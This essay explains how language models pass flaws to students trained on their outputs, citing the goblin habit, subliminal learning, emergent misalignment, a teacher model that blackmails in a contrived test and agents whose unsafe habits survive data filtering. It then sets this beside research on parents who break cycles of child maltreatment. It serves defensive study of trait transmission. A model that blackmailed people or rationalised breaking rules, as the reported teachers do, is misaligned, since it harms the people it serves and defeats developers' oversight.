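# How to stop a model's flaws from passing to the models trained from it

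## How a model's flaws reach the models trained from it

Companies that build large language models increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote. Developers call this distillation, with the older model as the teacher and the newer one as the student. The student picks up skills its developer wanted, such as mathematics, but it can also pick up unwanted traits, which are stable tendencies such as a verbal habit, a political slant, or a readiness to blackmail someone in a test scenario. In some experiments, a trait passed to the student even though researchers had removed every reference to it from the training data. Developers who want the skills without the traits can intervene at several points, from choosing the teacher to testing the finished student. Some of the ideas they might try come from research on parents who were abused as children and did not abuse their own.

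### The goblin habit

In one well-documented case from a commercial product, OpenAI's ChatGPT models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI explained why in April 2026. Its report, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), dates the first clear sign of the habit to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so staff began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody at OpenAI found this especially alarming. Mother Jones (2026) lists phrases that users reported to the press, including "sensible little goblin" and a description of ovens as "filthy little goblins".

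The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff looked at where the goblin mentions clustered. Users could choose ChatGPT's personality, which was set by a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality included instructions to use playful language and not take weighty subjects too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times the rate in all other responses.

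A playful prompt could explain why Nerdy users saw mentions of goblins, but not why those mentions became more common from one release to the next, so the staff examined reinforcement learning. In this part of training, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The staff compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

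OpenAI still had to explain the goblins that appeared without the Nerdy prompt. It tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion, although the reward applied only with the prompt. The habit then spread through training data, because developers keep complete answers sampled from a model, known as rollouts, and reuse some of them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model trains on prompts paired with model answers. Once the rollouts contained more goblins, so did the SFT data, and a model trained on that data produced goblins even more readily. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further searching found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

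OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward responsible from training and filtered creature words from the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI used the standing instructions of Codex, its coding tool, to tell the model not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted by Mother Jones. The instruction masked the habit without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that runs Codex without the instruction, for people who wanted the goblins back.

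OpenAI reports no experiment in which it retrained GPT-5.5 without the goblin examples, so outsiders can't tell how much of the last increase came from the SFT data and how much from the reward, which may still have been in use when the training began. This flaw was also easier to trace than a tendency to deceive would be, because a text search can count goblins but can't detect deception. Even so, the cause took months to find, and a whole model generation went through with the flaw in the meantime.

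### Training and distillation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a practitioner's guide from an AI company, divides training into three stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches the model language, general knowledge and broad reasoning, and produces a base model. Mid-training adds knowledge of a field, such as computer code or a company's documents. Post-training brings out particular behaviour, such as following instructions or holding a conversation.

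SFT and reinforcement learning, the two main methods of post-training, differ in how much the model learns from each answer. SFT supplies a target at every token, while reinforcement learning usually supplies one score for the whole attempt. For example, a model that answers "21" to a sum learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it made the mistake in the order of operations or in the arithmetic. But reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, including its mistakes, whereas SFT uses text from another source.

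In distillation, a model learns from another model. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on post-training, distinguishes two senses of the word in *Lecture 7*. In everyday use, it means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. In the older technical sense, a student model learns to match its teacher's full probability distribution. Distillation currently takes three forms.

The simplest way to train a student model from a teacher is to have the teacher answer a large set of prompts, then train the student on the answers with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer needs only the teacher's text, so this works even with a competitor's model that is available only through a paid interface.

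Where the developer can also read the teacher's probabilities, the student can train on those. At each position the training minimises

$$-\sum_k q(k)\,\log p(k),$$

where $q(k)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to token $k$, $p(k)$ is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The student thus learns the teacher's second and third choices as well as the word it settled on. This normally requires the two models to cut text into the same tokens, which, as Lambert notes, is part of why the method thrives inside a single company's family of models.

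In on-policy distillation, the third form, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token of it. Thinking Machines compares this to having a strong chess player grade each of your moves, and ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play. The penalty for a token $x$ is $\log p(x) - \log q(x)$, where $p$ is the student's probability and $q$ is the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the penalty is the logarithm of 10, about 2.3. If the two agree, it is zero. The method is meant to address compounding errors. A student trained only on its teacher's text has had no practice recovering from mistakes the teacher would not make, so after one such mistake it drifts further from the text it was trained on.

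In all three forms, the student is trained to match the teacher's behaviour. The formulas don't separate the teacher's skill from its bad habits, so a student that matched its teacher perfectly would have both.

Developers accept this because the savings are large. Lambert estimates that a single preference judgement costs between one and ten dollars or more from a human, and less than a cent from a model. Lambert also says that distillation now produces better example answers at scale than most human writers do. Thinking Machines cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of Chinese open models, for a student that had already trained on a teacher's text and scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 graphics processor (GPU) hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800.

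The datasets have grown accordingly. Stanford's Alpaca, an early public set from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. No team reads that much text, so software does any checking that takes place.

By 2026 laboratories were also using distillation to combine several models into one. Many now train a separate expert for each field by reinforcement learning and then distil all the experts into one student, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of published recipes. DeepSeek-V4 was trained this way, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten teachers. These teachers are usually no bigger than the student. They are versions of the same base model, each trained further in one field, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base.

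How much distillation contributes to a finished model is disputed. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert discusses Chinese laboratories that train on American models' outputs, and argues that distillation's share of performance is falling as reinforcement learning grows. That argument is about performance, and character is a separate question. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of the Gemini models' safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together rather than from later stages, but warns against assuming the same of other model families. The goblins support that caution because they began with a reward, though SFT data may well have spread them further.

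### Three routes

The simplest way for a flaw to pass to a new model is through training examples that contain it. Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic. According to Lambert, their supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data include answers sampled from Claude, such phrases recur in those answers, and a student trained to predict the next token learns them along with everything else. A developer who knows what to look for can search for examples like these.

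A student can also acquire a flaw by generalising from examples that show only something related to it. Researchers had already found that models trained on a narrow set of deliberately misaligned examples behave worse in situations far from those examples, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirm and further examine this effect in *Conditional misalignment*. The misalignment spreads unevenly, and Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* that this depends on the structure of the dataset and on how hard the tasks are for the model. In distillation, the related material can look innocent. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traced much of one student's readiness to blackmail, in a highly contrived test, to its teacher's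 answers to roleplay prompts.

Finally, a trait can pass through data that show no sign of it. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, and described it in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student model trained only on number sequences from a teacher that favoured owls came to favour owls too. In experiments with favourite animals and trees, students named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

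*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a case closer to practical use, involving agents (models that carry out tasks by calling software tools). The researchers gave an agent an unsafe habit, filtered its work records and trained students on what was left. The students picked up the unsafe habit, even though the remaining records showed less consequential actions than the unmodified model's records did. Copying the visible choices should have made the students more cautious.

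The records did, however, show the teacher's writing style throughout, even though they did not display the habit. In the same study, a simple classifier that counted words could perfectly separate the flawed teacher's records from the original model's. The flawed teacher wrote plans of roughly 9 to 14 words and always opened with a command, while the original model wrote about 65 words.

The border between related and unrelated data is also hard to draw. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026), the teacher model had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made up justifications for breaking a rule against them. Students picked up the rationalising even from dilemmas in which the rules allowed either choice. The teacher's reasoning in those dilemmas may already have leaned the wrong way, too slightly for a reader to object to any one answer,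 or the flaw may have passed through something other than what the reasoning said. A developer who cannot tell which explanation is right should be slow to rely on deleting offending examples, because that works only if there are such examples to find.

### Measuring ability and trait together

The difficulty is getting a teacher's skills without its flaws. A developer can avoid the flaws by not using the teacher, but then the student doesn't gain the skills, while copying everything passes on both. Any claim of success therefore needs to measure both how much useful ability the student gained and how much of the flaws it picked up.

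Tests of ability alone can miss an inherited trait. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers planted a preference in a teacher model, then trained students on its worked solutions to school mathematics problems, from which they had removed the terms for that preference. The students acquired the preference at every dataset size, but their accuracy on new mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of that of control students, whose teacher had no such preference.

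Testing only for the trait can make a model look safer than it is, because a model can be too weak to misbehave. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy trained a small Llama model on the answers of a teacher that blackmails almost every time in a well-known test. The student blackmailed at most about 3% of the time, but 28 of its 60 completions in that scenario broke down into gibberish or stray formatting. Conmy interprets the low rate as mostly a sign that the model was too small to carry the scenario through. A repair that ruined a student's abilities would also score well for safety, for the same reason.

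*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used teacher models trained to hold certain opinions to generate data for ordinary tasks, with no opinion questions. All three student models picked up the teachers' value preferences, but their accuracy on the tasks did not reliably improve.

Both numbers need a baseline. Students in the owl experiments scored 12% with no favourite to inherit, and without that figure the researchers would have overestimated the teacher's influence. *Imprinting* (2026) used a stricter comparison. Its two teachers began as the same model and trained on the same scenarios, but one learned to accept the risk of harm to people and the other learned to avoid it. Their students then differed in the same way, so the teacher was the natural explanation.

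Gains in ability also need a control, which developers may be more tempted to skip. CTGT, a company that sells AI models to the finance industry, trained students on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which it had found to be heavily censored on topics sensitive in China. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports that the students improved at financial reasoning and showed no more censorship than their base model. This is a vendor's study of its own product, and Conmy found that political falsehoods did pass from a different Chinese teacher to a different student. A side comparison in the paper is more useful. A student trained on its own outputs reached the same financial score, so the censored teacher was unnecessary for that job.

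In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) report a method that finds a hidden trait in the changes training makes to a student model's weights, then suppresses it with almost no effect on task performance. The traits they tested were preferences for animals, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a trait like deception.

It also helps to measure the trait in more than one setting. Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies for emergent misalignment can remove it from standard tests while it still appears when some feature of the context triggers it. OpenAI counted goblin mentions both with and without the Nerdy prompt, and learned more than it would have from either count alone.

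### Where a developer can step in

The decisions come in roughly this order:

1. Screen the teacher for unwanted traits before using it, and screen the data it produces.
2. Choose the student, including whether it should share a base model with the teacher.
3. Delete the suspect examples, or keep their prompts and have a model without the trait rewrite the answers.
4. Adjust the training itself, so that the student takes in the skill and less of the trait.
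5. Train the student on reasons for rejecting the flaw, in the hope that these hold in situations the examples never covered.
6. Test the finished student for ability and trait, and remove what got through.
7. Keep the flaw from coming back when the student's own rollouts enter the data for the next model.

OpenAI did most of the things on this list late and out of order. It noticed the habit in released models and then traced it to the reward and the data, but by then it was already training another model.

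## What sets apart parents who do not repeat the abuse they suffered

Since the late 1960s, researchers have asked whether people who suffered abuse or neglect in childhood go on to maltreat their own children. They do so at a higher rate than other parents, but most do not. To explain the difference, psychologists have looked mainly at supportive relationships and at reflection on the past. Nearly all their evidence is observational, meaning they recorded what happened in families but did not control who found a kind partner or saw a therapist.

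### How often maltreatment recurs

The psychologists Joan Kaufman and Edward Zigler reviewed the early studies in 1987 and estimated that about 30% of parents who were abused as children repeat the abuse. People still quote that figure, but rates in single studies vary widely. *Patterns of continuity and discontinuity of childhood maltreatment across generations* (Madigan, Turgeon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which the rates ranged from 7% to 88%.

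Published rates vary partly because researchers count different things. *Intergenerational continuity of multidimensional patterns of child maltreatment exposure* distinguishes transmission, in which a maltreated parent maltreats their child, from continuity, in which the child is maltreated by anyone. Most published rates combine the two. For example, if a mother was sexually abused as a girl and a neighbour later abuses her daughter, that is continuity without transmission.

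Whether a study starts from the parents or the children matters even more. Madigan and colleagues pooled 30 studies covering 76,047 pairs of parent and child. Both parent and child had been maltreated in 17.1% of the pairs, only the parent in 23.6%, only the child in 11.4%, and neither in 47.8%. So 40.7% of the parents had been maltreated, and about 42% of those parents had a child who was also maltreated. Of the 28.5% of children who had been maltreated, 60% had a maltreated parent. Only the 42% figure measures a maltreated parent's risk, because the 60% figure leaves out every maltreated parent whose child was not maltreated.

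The same sums work for a large set of Australian child protection records, 32,574 pairs, which Madigan and colleagues also report:

| | Maltreated parents whose child suffered maltreatment | Other parents whose child suffered maltreatment | Maltreated children who had a maltreated parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pooled studies | 42% | 19% | 60% |
| Australian records | 24% | 3% | 44% |

Early researchers often started from the abusive families, which is how the idea of an almost inevitable cycle took hold. *The 'Cycle of Abuse'* (Buchanan, 1999) lists a rate of 100% from a 1971 study that looked back from severely abusing families. *Child Abuse and Neglect Are Intergenerational Problems* (2026), an opinion article in Deseret News, describes a forthcoming study of Californian records led by the economist Jason Baron, in which roughly 70 to 80% of children with a confirmed report of maltreatment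 had a parent with earlier contact with child protective services. This study also looks back from the children, and "contact" covers much more than confirmed abuse.

Relying on memory also distorts the findings. Madigan and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 52% of people with a record of childhood maltreatment mentioned it when asked later. In their own data, the share of families with maltreatment in both generations was 18.4 percentage points higher in studies that collected data on both generations at one time than in studies that followed families over the years. They suspect that using one informant for both generations makes the link look stronger than it is.

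Researchers also need a comparison group to interpret a rate, just as they did in the owl experiments, where some students had a teacher with no favourite animal. Maltreated parents had nearly eight times the rate of other parents in the Australian records and about twice the rate in the pooled studies. Poverty probably explains part of the wider gap, because it is associated with maltreatment in both generations, so researchers who compare families with similar incomes should expect a smaller gap.

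*What Are the Mechanisms Underpinning Intergenerational Transmission of Violence Perpetration?* (Meinck, Lu and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate that maltreated parents have a 65% chance of maltreating their own children. That is well above both forward-looking rates in the table.

### Closer watch on some families

Even a study that follows children forward can be biased if it relies on official records, because agencies may watch some families more closely than others. Widom, Czaja and DuMont (2015), in *Intergenerational transmission of child abuse and neglect*, designed a study that could detect this bias. They compared 908 children whose abuse or neglect had come before the courts in a Midwestern area of the United States between 1967 and 1971 with 667 children from the same neighbourhoods, matched as closely as possible on age, sex, race and social class. About forty years later,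 they interviewed 649 people from both groups, who were then 47 years old on average, along with 697 of their offspring, and searched child protection agencies' records.

Of the adults with a maltreatment history, 21.4% had been reported to agencies for child maltreatment, compared with 11.7% of the others. The gap was clear for neglect (18.0% against 9.5%) and sexual abuse (7.7% against 3.4%). For physical abuse, which people usually have in mind when they speak of a cycle, the figures were 6.9% and 5.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The parents' own answers also showed little difference, with about a quarter of each group describing severe violence towards a child.

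The researchers then looked only at the parents who admitted to abuse or neglect. The agencies had a report on 30.9% of those with a childhood record and 15.0% of those without one. Among offspring who said they had suffered maltreatment, the figures were 29.3% and 15.4%. The two groups should have had similar shares if agencies watched everyone equally. Widom told NICHD, the American institute for child health research, in an interview that the gap could arise because a family with a history may receive more services, and so meet more professionals who are legally required to report what they see.

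Families with a history were thus about twice as likely to come to official notice for behaviour that both groups admitted, which is roughly the size of the gap in reports that needed explaining. This doesn't show that the cycle is an illusion, because two parents can give the same answer on a questionnaire about cases of very different severity, and Widom and colleagues leave open whether the known families were more visible or more troubled. In their own answers, which don't depend on any agency, the offspring of maltreated parents reported more neglect and more sexual abuse than the comparison group did on some measures. They did not report significantly more physical abuse.

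*Parenting after a history of childhood maltreatment* (Chamberlain, Gee and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar finding on physical abuse from a study of 927 mothers, mostly poor, in the 1970s and 1980s. Mothers with a history of physical abuse were more isolated and under more stress, but protective services received reports about their children no more often than about other children. Chamberlain and colleagues have low confidence in that finding.

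Baron's Californian study, by contrast, is a good argument against surveillance as the full explanation for why abuse recurs in families. According to Deseret News, parents who had suffered physical abuse tended to have children who suffered physical abuse, and likewise for neglect and sexual abuse. People whose biological father had maltreated them were also more likely to have children maltreated by a biological father. Extra monitoring should raise reports of every kind, without reproducing these patterns. Rates were similar where the original abuser was not a biological relative, which counts against a purely genetic explanation. But the study relies on agency records, and its finding on physical abuse conflicts with the interviews that Widom and colleagues carried out.

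### The Minnesota mothers

The best-known evidence on parents who do not repeat the abuse they suffered comes from a study in Minneapolis. In the 1970s the psychologist Byron Egeland and the paediatrician Amos Deinard recruited 267 women who were expecting a first child, lived at or below the poverty line and attended public health clinics. They recruited during pregnancy to study the causes of maltreatment before any had occurred, and chose poor women because they expected maltreatment to be more common among them. The project still follows the children, who are now in their forties. *Insights into child abuse and neglect* (Nivison, Labella and colleagues, 2024) describes its history.

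The team interviewed the women about a month before birth, collected nurses' ratings of the newborns, and visited the homes repeatedly during the first year. Visitors looked for violence in the household, poor physical care, bad living conditions and neglect. By the time the children were two, the team had identified maltreatment in about 10% of families, compared with a reported rate of 1 to 2% for the city. Younger and less educated mothers with less social support were more likely to maltreat their children. The baby's temperament, premature birth, and the mother's anxiety, aggression or impulsivity made little difference. How a mother and baby behaved together during feeding and play at three and six months was a better predictor of maltreatment.

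When the children were about four, the researchers asked the mothers how much support they had received in their own childhoods, how their families showed affection and punished children, and whether they had suffered abuse or neglect. Of the mothers who described maltreatment, 40% had maltreated their own child. Another 30% gave care the team called "borderline" because it suspected maltreatment, and the remaining 30% raised no such suspicion. The reported rate depends heavily on whether borderline care is counted. Buchanan gives a rate of 70% for the Minnesota parents, which matches the first two groups combined.

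Egeland, Deborah Jacobvitz and Alan Sroufe published the comparison of mothers who did and did not repeat the pattern in 1988. Three things were more common among the mothers who had broken it:

- emotional support from a non-abusive adult during childhood;
- therapy lasting at least six months, at any point in life;
- an emotionally supportive and satisfying relationship in adulthood.

The mothers who repeated the pattern had more stressful lives and were more likely to be anxious, dependent, immature or depressed.

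In the study, which people often call prospective, the team followed the children from before birth but relied on the mothers' memories of their own childhoods. It asked for those memories after the first years of parenting were over. A mother who was coping well might by then remember a kind grandmother more readily than a mother who was not. The groups were also small (10% of 267 families is about 27), and every family was poor.

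Four years is also a short time for judging whether a parent has broken the pattern. Between 2013 and 2016 the project recoded all its records up to age 17½, using stricter definitions, and classed 102 of the 267 children as having suffered physical abuse, sexual abuse or neglect. It found no maltreatment for 81 and could not classify 84. The new count includes sexual abuse by people outside the family, so it doesn't show how many mothers maltreated their children. Still, it makes it likely that some children who were safe at four were maltreated later.

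### Supportive relationships

Two of the three Minnesota findings concern relationships with other adults, and the third, therapy, is partly such a relationship too. Other teams have since tested whether these relationships weaken the link between generations. In *Safe, stable, nurturing relationships as a moderator of intergenerational continuity*, Schofield, Lee and Merrick (2013) combined the studies that had followed families over time and measured such relationships. They concluded that some relationships between a parent and another adult, such as a romantic partner, co-parent or supportive friend, may weaken the link. The evidence was thin, because four of their studies came from the same special issue of a journal as the meta-analysis, and a wider search found only one more.

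Researchers also disagree about how the protection works. In *Breaking the Cycle of Maltreatment*, Thornberry, Henry and colleagues (2013) used a long-running study in Rochester, New York. They found that good relationships with a partner and with the child in early adulthood went with lower odds of maltreatment. This was direct protection, which applies to parents in general. They did not find that these relationships buffered parents against the effect of their own maltreatment, as the idea of a broken cycle suggests.

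An invented example shows the difference between direct protection and buffering. Suppose that, among parents without a supportive partner, 40% of those who were maltreated as children maltreat their own children, compared with 20% of the rest. Under direct protection, a supportive partner might halve both rates, to 20% and 10%, so the maltreated parents would still be at twice the risk of the others. Under buffering, a supportive partner would lower the first rate to 20% and leave the second at 20%, so the childhood history would no longer affect the risk. Direct protection is well worth having, but if a good relationship provides only that, it makes parenting safer without changing whatever the parent carried over from childhood.

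More than forty attachment researchers took a more confident view in a joint statement, Granqvist, Sroufe and colleagues' *Disorganized attachment in infancy* (2017). It says there is "robust evidence" that stable, safe and nurturing relationships can break cycles of abuse, including relationships that arise naturally rather than through treatment. For naturally occurring relationships, "robust" seems too strong, because the evidence is a handful of studies that disagree about the mechanism.

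Meinck and colleagues conducted a realist review, which asks how and in what circumstances something happens and accepts both interviews and statistics as evidence. In 28 studies of how violence passes between generations, including violence between partners and violent crime, they found five routes. Children may come to see violence and harmful ideas about men and women as normal. They may imitate the violence. They may also grow up unable to manage strong emotions, in circumstances such as poverty that leave them vulnerable, or with damaged relationships.

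If those routes are right, a supportive adult could help in several ways. A grandmother who never hits gives a child someone else to imitate, and a partner who objects to shouting makes it seem less normal. The review can't show which of these matters most, because nine of its twenty primary studies had data from only one generation, and none recorded what was happening when the violence took place, such as a child misbehaving or parents fighting.

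### Reflection on the past

The second explanation came from clinical work. "Ghosts in the Nursery" (1975), by the American psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg and her colleagues Edna Adelson and Vivian Shapiro, describes home visits to mothers who were failing their babies. One young mother sat apart while her baby screamed, as if she could not hear. She could describe the abandonment and cruelty of her own childhood, but in a flat voice. After a therapist helped her grieve over it, she began to pick up and comfort her baby.

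Fraiberg and her colleagues concluded from cases like this one that the parents who repeated their past remembered what had happened to them but not how it had felt. They argued that a parent who remembers being frightened and hurt will side with the child, while one who has shut those feelings out is liable to side with the person who caused them. They were generalising from a few families in treatment and had no comparison group, but the idea was precise enough for others to try to measure.

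Carol George, Nancy Kaplan and Mary Main developed the Adult Attachment Interview in the 1980s. It takes about an hour. The interviewer asks for five words that describe the person's childhood relationship with each parent, then for memories that support each word. Scorers pay more attention to how coherently the person talks about their childhood than to how happy it was. Someone who calls a mother "loving" but can only recall being locked out of the house would score poorly, while someone who describes neglect plainly, with examples and some sense of why the parents behaved as they did, would score well and count as secure.

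Peter Fonagy and colleagues in London measured reflective functioning, the capacity to understand one's own and other people's behaviour in terms of thoughts and feelings. For a 1991 paper, they rated this capacity in interviews with couples expecting a first child, then tested the children's attachment after their first birthdays. In the test, called the Strange Situation, the parent briefly leaves the child twice in an unfamiliar room, and observers note whether the child seeks and accepts comfort when the parent returns. Parents with higher ratings were more likely to have securely attached children. In a later report on the same families, the team identified 27 mothers who had suffered serious deprivation in childhood. All ten with high reflective functioning had secure children, compared with one of the seventeen with low ratings.

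The result is strong for such a small group, and because the interviews took place before the birth, the baby can't have affected them. But the study measured the child's attachment, and insecure attachment is very different from abuse. Even disorganised attachment, the most worrying form, in which the child shows fear or conflict towards the parent, is a poor guide to maltreatment. Granqvist and colleagues stress that many maltreated infants do not show it and that many infants who do show it have not been maltreated. So the London result supports a link between reflection and sensitive parenting, but only indirectly supports a link between reflection and the end of abuse.

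The interview also led to the idea of earned security. Some adults describe a harsh childhood but talk about it coherently, and researchers assumed they had overcome a bad start. In 2002 Glenn Roisman and colleagues checked this against the Minnesota records. The children of the original 267 mothers had taken the interview at 19, and the project's researchers had directly observed over many years how their mothers treated them. Those observations showed that the young adults classed as earned-secure from their own accounts had, on the whole, received relatively supportive care. They also had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, which may have made them remember their childhoods as harsher than they were.

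In a 2006 follow-up experiment, Roisman and two colleagues put some students in a sad mood before the interview, and more of those students were classified as earned-secure. The sad mood could not have changed their childhoods, so the category at least partly reflected how people felt when they were interviewed.

People can still recover. The 2002 study also looked at young people whom observers had classed as insecure in infancy but who were secure at 19, and found that their romantic relationships were going well. But researchers can't reliably distinguish people who overcame a bad childhood from people who remember a decent one gloomily using only a single account each person gives in adulthood. Many studies of parents who broke the cycle rely on such accounts alone.

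### Causes and consequences

Even if mothers who break the pattern do have better partners, more therapy and more coherent memories, they may have differed from the others before any of that happened. Madigan and colleagues cite the Australian research, which found that parents who repeated the pattern were younger when their first child was born, had more children and were less often married. A woman with more time, fewer pressures and a steadier temper may find it easier to attract a kind partner, keep weekly appointments and avoid hitting her children, even if neither the partner nor the therapy changed her.

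*Narratives about Breaking the Cycle of Intergenerational Violence in Families* (Mielityinen, Laajasalo and Paavilainen, 2026) is a small Finnish study based on written accounts from 15 parents who had suffered physical maltreatment and grown up with violence between their own parents. Eleven reported no violence in their current families. Four had used physical violence on their children or still did. The researchers combined the accounts into three composite characters but kept the parents' own words in the quotations.

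"Anita" stands for parents who say that they rejected violence early and for good. She made that decision as a teenager and only later chose a husband from a gentle family. His mother became an example to her. If that order is right, her choice of husband was at least as much a result of her decision as a cause of it. "Erika" had a more violent childhood and describes constant effort. She felt tempted to grab her raging toddler by the hair and learned to walk away. She went to therapy because she worried about being a cold mother, so her concern for her children came before the treatment. The therapy may have helped a great deal, but a survey that only compared her with a parent who never sought help could not separate the effect of therapy from that of her motivation.

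The supportive adult in childhood is the hardest of the three Minnesota findings to explain away like this, because children have little choice about who looks after them. Anita had loving grandparents, an older half-sister and admired teachers. But a child with such people nearby may have suffered less, or been easier for adults to like.

The evidence on reflection has a similar problem. A coherent account of a painful childhood may help a parent to behave differently, but people may also become able to give one once their lives are calmer. The London interviews took place before the births, which rules out an effect of the baby, but any recovery the mother had made came earlier and could have shaped her account.

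The third Finnish composite, "Kira", suggests that insight alone may not be enough. She represents the four parents who had continued the maltreatment. She understands her past well and recognises the moments when her own parents would have lashed out. Of one such moment she says, "Once, I ended up doing the same thing my father did." She knew where the impulse came from but still slapped her children and pulled their hair. In one account, things changed when her mother-in-law told her that the way she shouted at the children was wrong. After that she asked for help.

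Fifteen volunteers cannot show how often any of this happens. They responded to a public call and wrote about 20 pages in total. Some were asked what lay behind their success, a question that invites people to credit their own resolve. Their accounts are more useful for identifying the factors a causal test would have to separate: the decision to be different, the people who made it easier, an understanding of the past, and practice at stopping in a heated moment. These tend to occur together in ordinary families, and only randomised trials, which assign help by lot, can begin to separate their effects.

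## What treatments for families achieved and what they suggest trying on models

Several teams have run randomised trials of help for families, and most judged success by the child's attachment to the parent, which observers can rate in a laboratory within months. Abuse is rarer and largely hidden, so counting it requires more families and more years. The trials of nurse visiting come closest to counting it.

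### Insight compared with parenting lessons

*Fostering secure attachment in infants in maltreating families through preventive interventions* (Cicchetti, Rogosch and Toth, 2006) compared a treatment meant to improve a mother's insight with one that teaches her skills. The researchers recruited 137 mothers of one-year-olds from American families with a record of maltreatment. About two thirds of the infants had suffered abuse or neglect themselves, and the others had a brother or sister who had. The mothers reported more abuse and neglect in their own childhoods than 52 similarly poor mothers from families with no such record.

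The researchers assigned 53 of the mothers to infant–parent psychotherapy, which grew out of Selma Fraiberg's home visits and is now usually called child-parent psychotherapy. A therapist visited the home each week for a year, watched the baby with the mother, and helped her notice when feelings from her own childhood were affecting how she saw the child. The therapist taught no techniques. Another 49 mothers had a year of weekly lessons on child development, parenting techniques, managing stress and finding support. The remaining 35 had only the services such families normally receive.

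At the start, only one of the 137 infants was securely attached. After the year of treatment, 61% of the children whose mothers had the psychotherapy were, as were 55% of those whose mothers had the lessons and 2% of the untreated. The difference between the two treatments could easily be due to chance. Both figures make the treatments look better than they should, though, because 40% of the mothers offered psychotherapy and 51% of those offered lessons never took part, and the researchers counted them as untreated. With every family kept in its original group, the rates were 41% for psychotherapy, 30% for lessons and zero for families offered neither.

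The team had expected the psychotherapy to work better than the other treatment. They also measured what each treatment was meant to change, including mothers' feelings about their own mothers, sensitivity to the baby, attitudes to parenting and stress. None of these improved more in the treated groups than in the others, so the trial shows that both treatments improved attachment but doesn't show how they did so.

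Psychotherapy and the lessons were no longer tied when Stronach, Toth and colleagues (2013) tested the children again a year after treatment ended, in *Preventive interventions and sustained attachment security in maltreated children*. More children were securely attached in the psychotherapy group than in either the lessons group or the group with ordinary services, and this held when every family was counted in its original group. The psychotherapy group also had an advantage on disorganised attachment, but it disappeared in that stricter comparison. Mothers in all the groups reported similar levels of behaviour problems.

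This is the best evidence from any of the trials that insight adds something to practice, because the lessons worked as well at first but their effect faded. But it comes from a single sample, in which nearly half of the mothers offered treatment declined it, and the outcome was only a proxy for maltreatment.

### Coaching parents as they act

*Enhancing attachment organization among maltreated children* (Bernard, Dozier and colleagues, 2012) tested a much shorter programme, Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up (ABC). Agencies working with child protection services in an American city referred the families, and the researchers assigned 60 children to ABC and 60 to a control programme. Both programmes consisted of ten weekly sessions at home, but the control sessions were about children's language and thinking. The control families therefore received as much attention as the ABC families,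 unlike the untreated mothers in the earlier trial.

In ABC, a coach comments on what the parent is doing as it happens. For example, while parent and child make pudding together, the coach might praise the parent each time they follow the child's lead. Two sessions deal with behaviour that frightens children, such as threats and harsh discipline. Another two deal with "voices from the past", the automatic reactions that parents learned from how their own parents treated them. The coach helps the parent recognise these reactions and practise overriding them.

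At least a month after the sessions ended, 32% of the children in the ABC group had disorganised attachments, compared with 57% of the control group. More were also secure (52% against 33%), but that difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded children over two. The researchers had no access to the families' records, so this trial too provides no direct evidence about abuse.

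ABC combines reflection with practice, and the trial can't separate their effects. ABC Parenting's *Peer-Reviewed Publications* lists a 2025 study by Berlin and colleagues in which the coaches' live feedback predicted how sensitive mothers became. This suggests that the practice helped, but it is a correlation within the programme.

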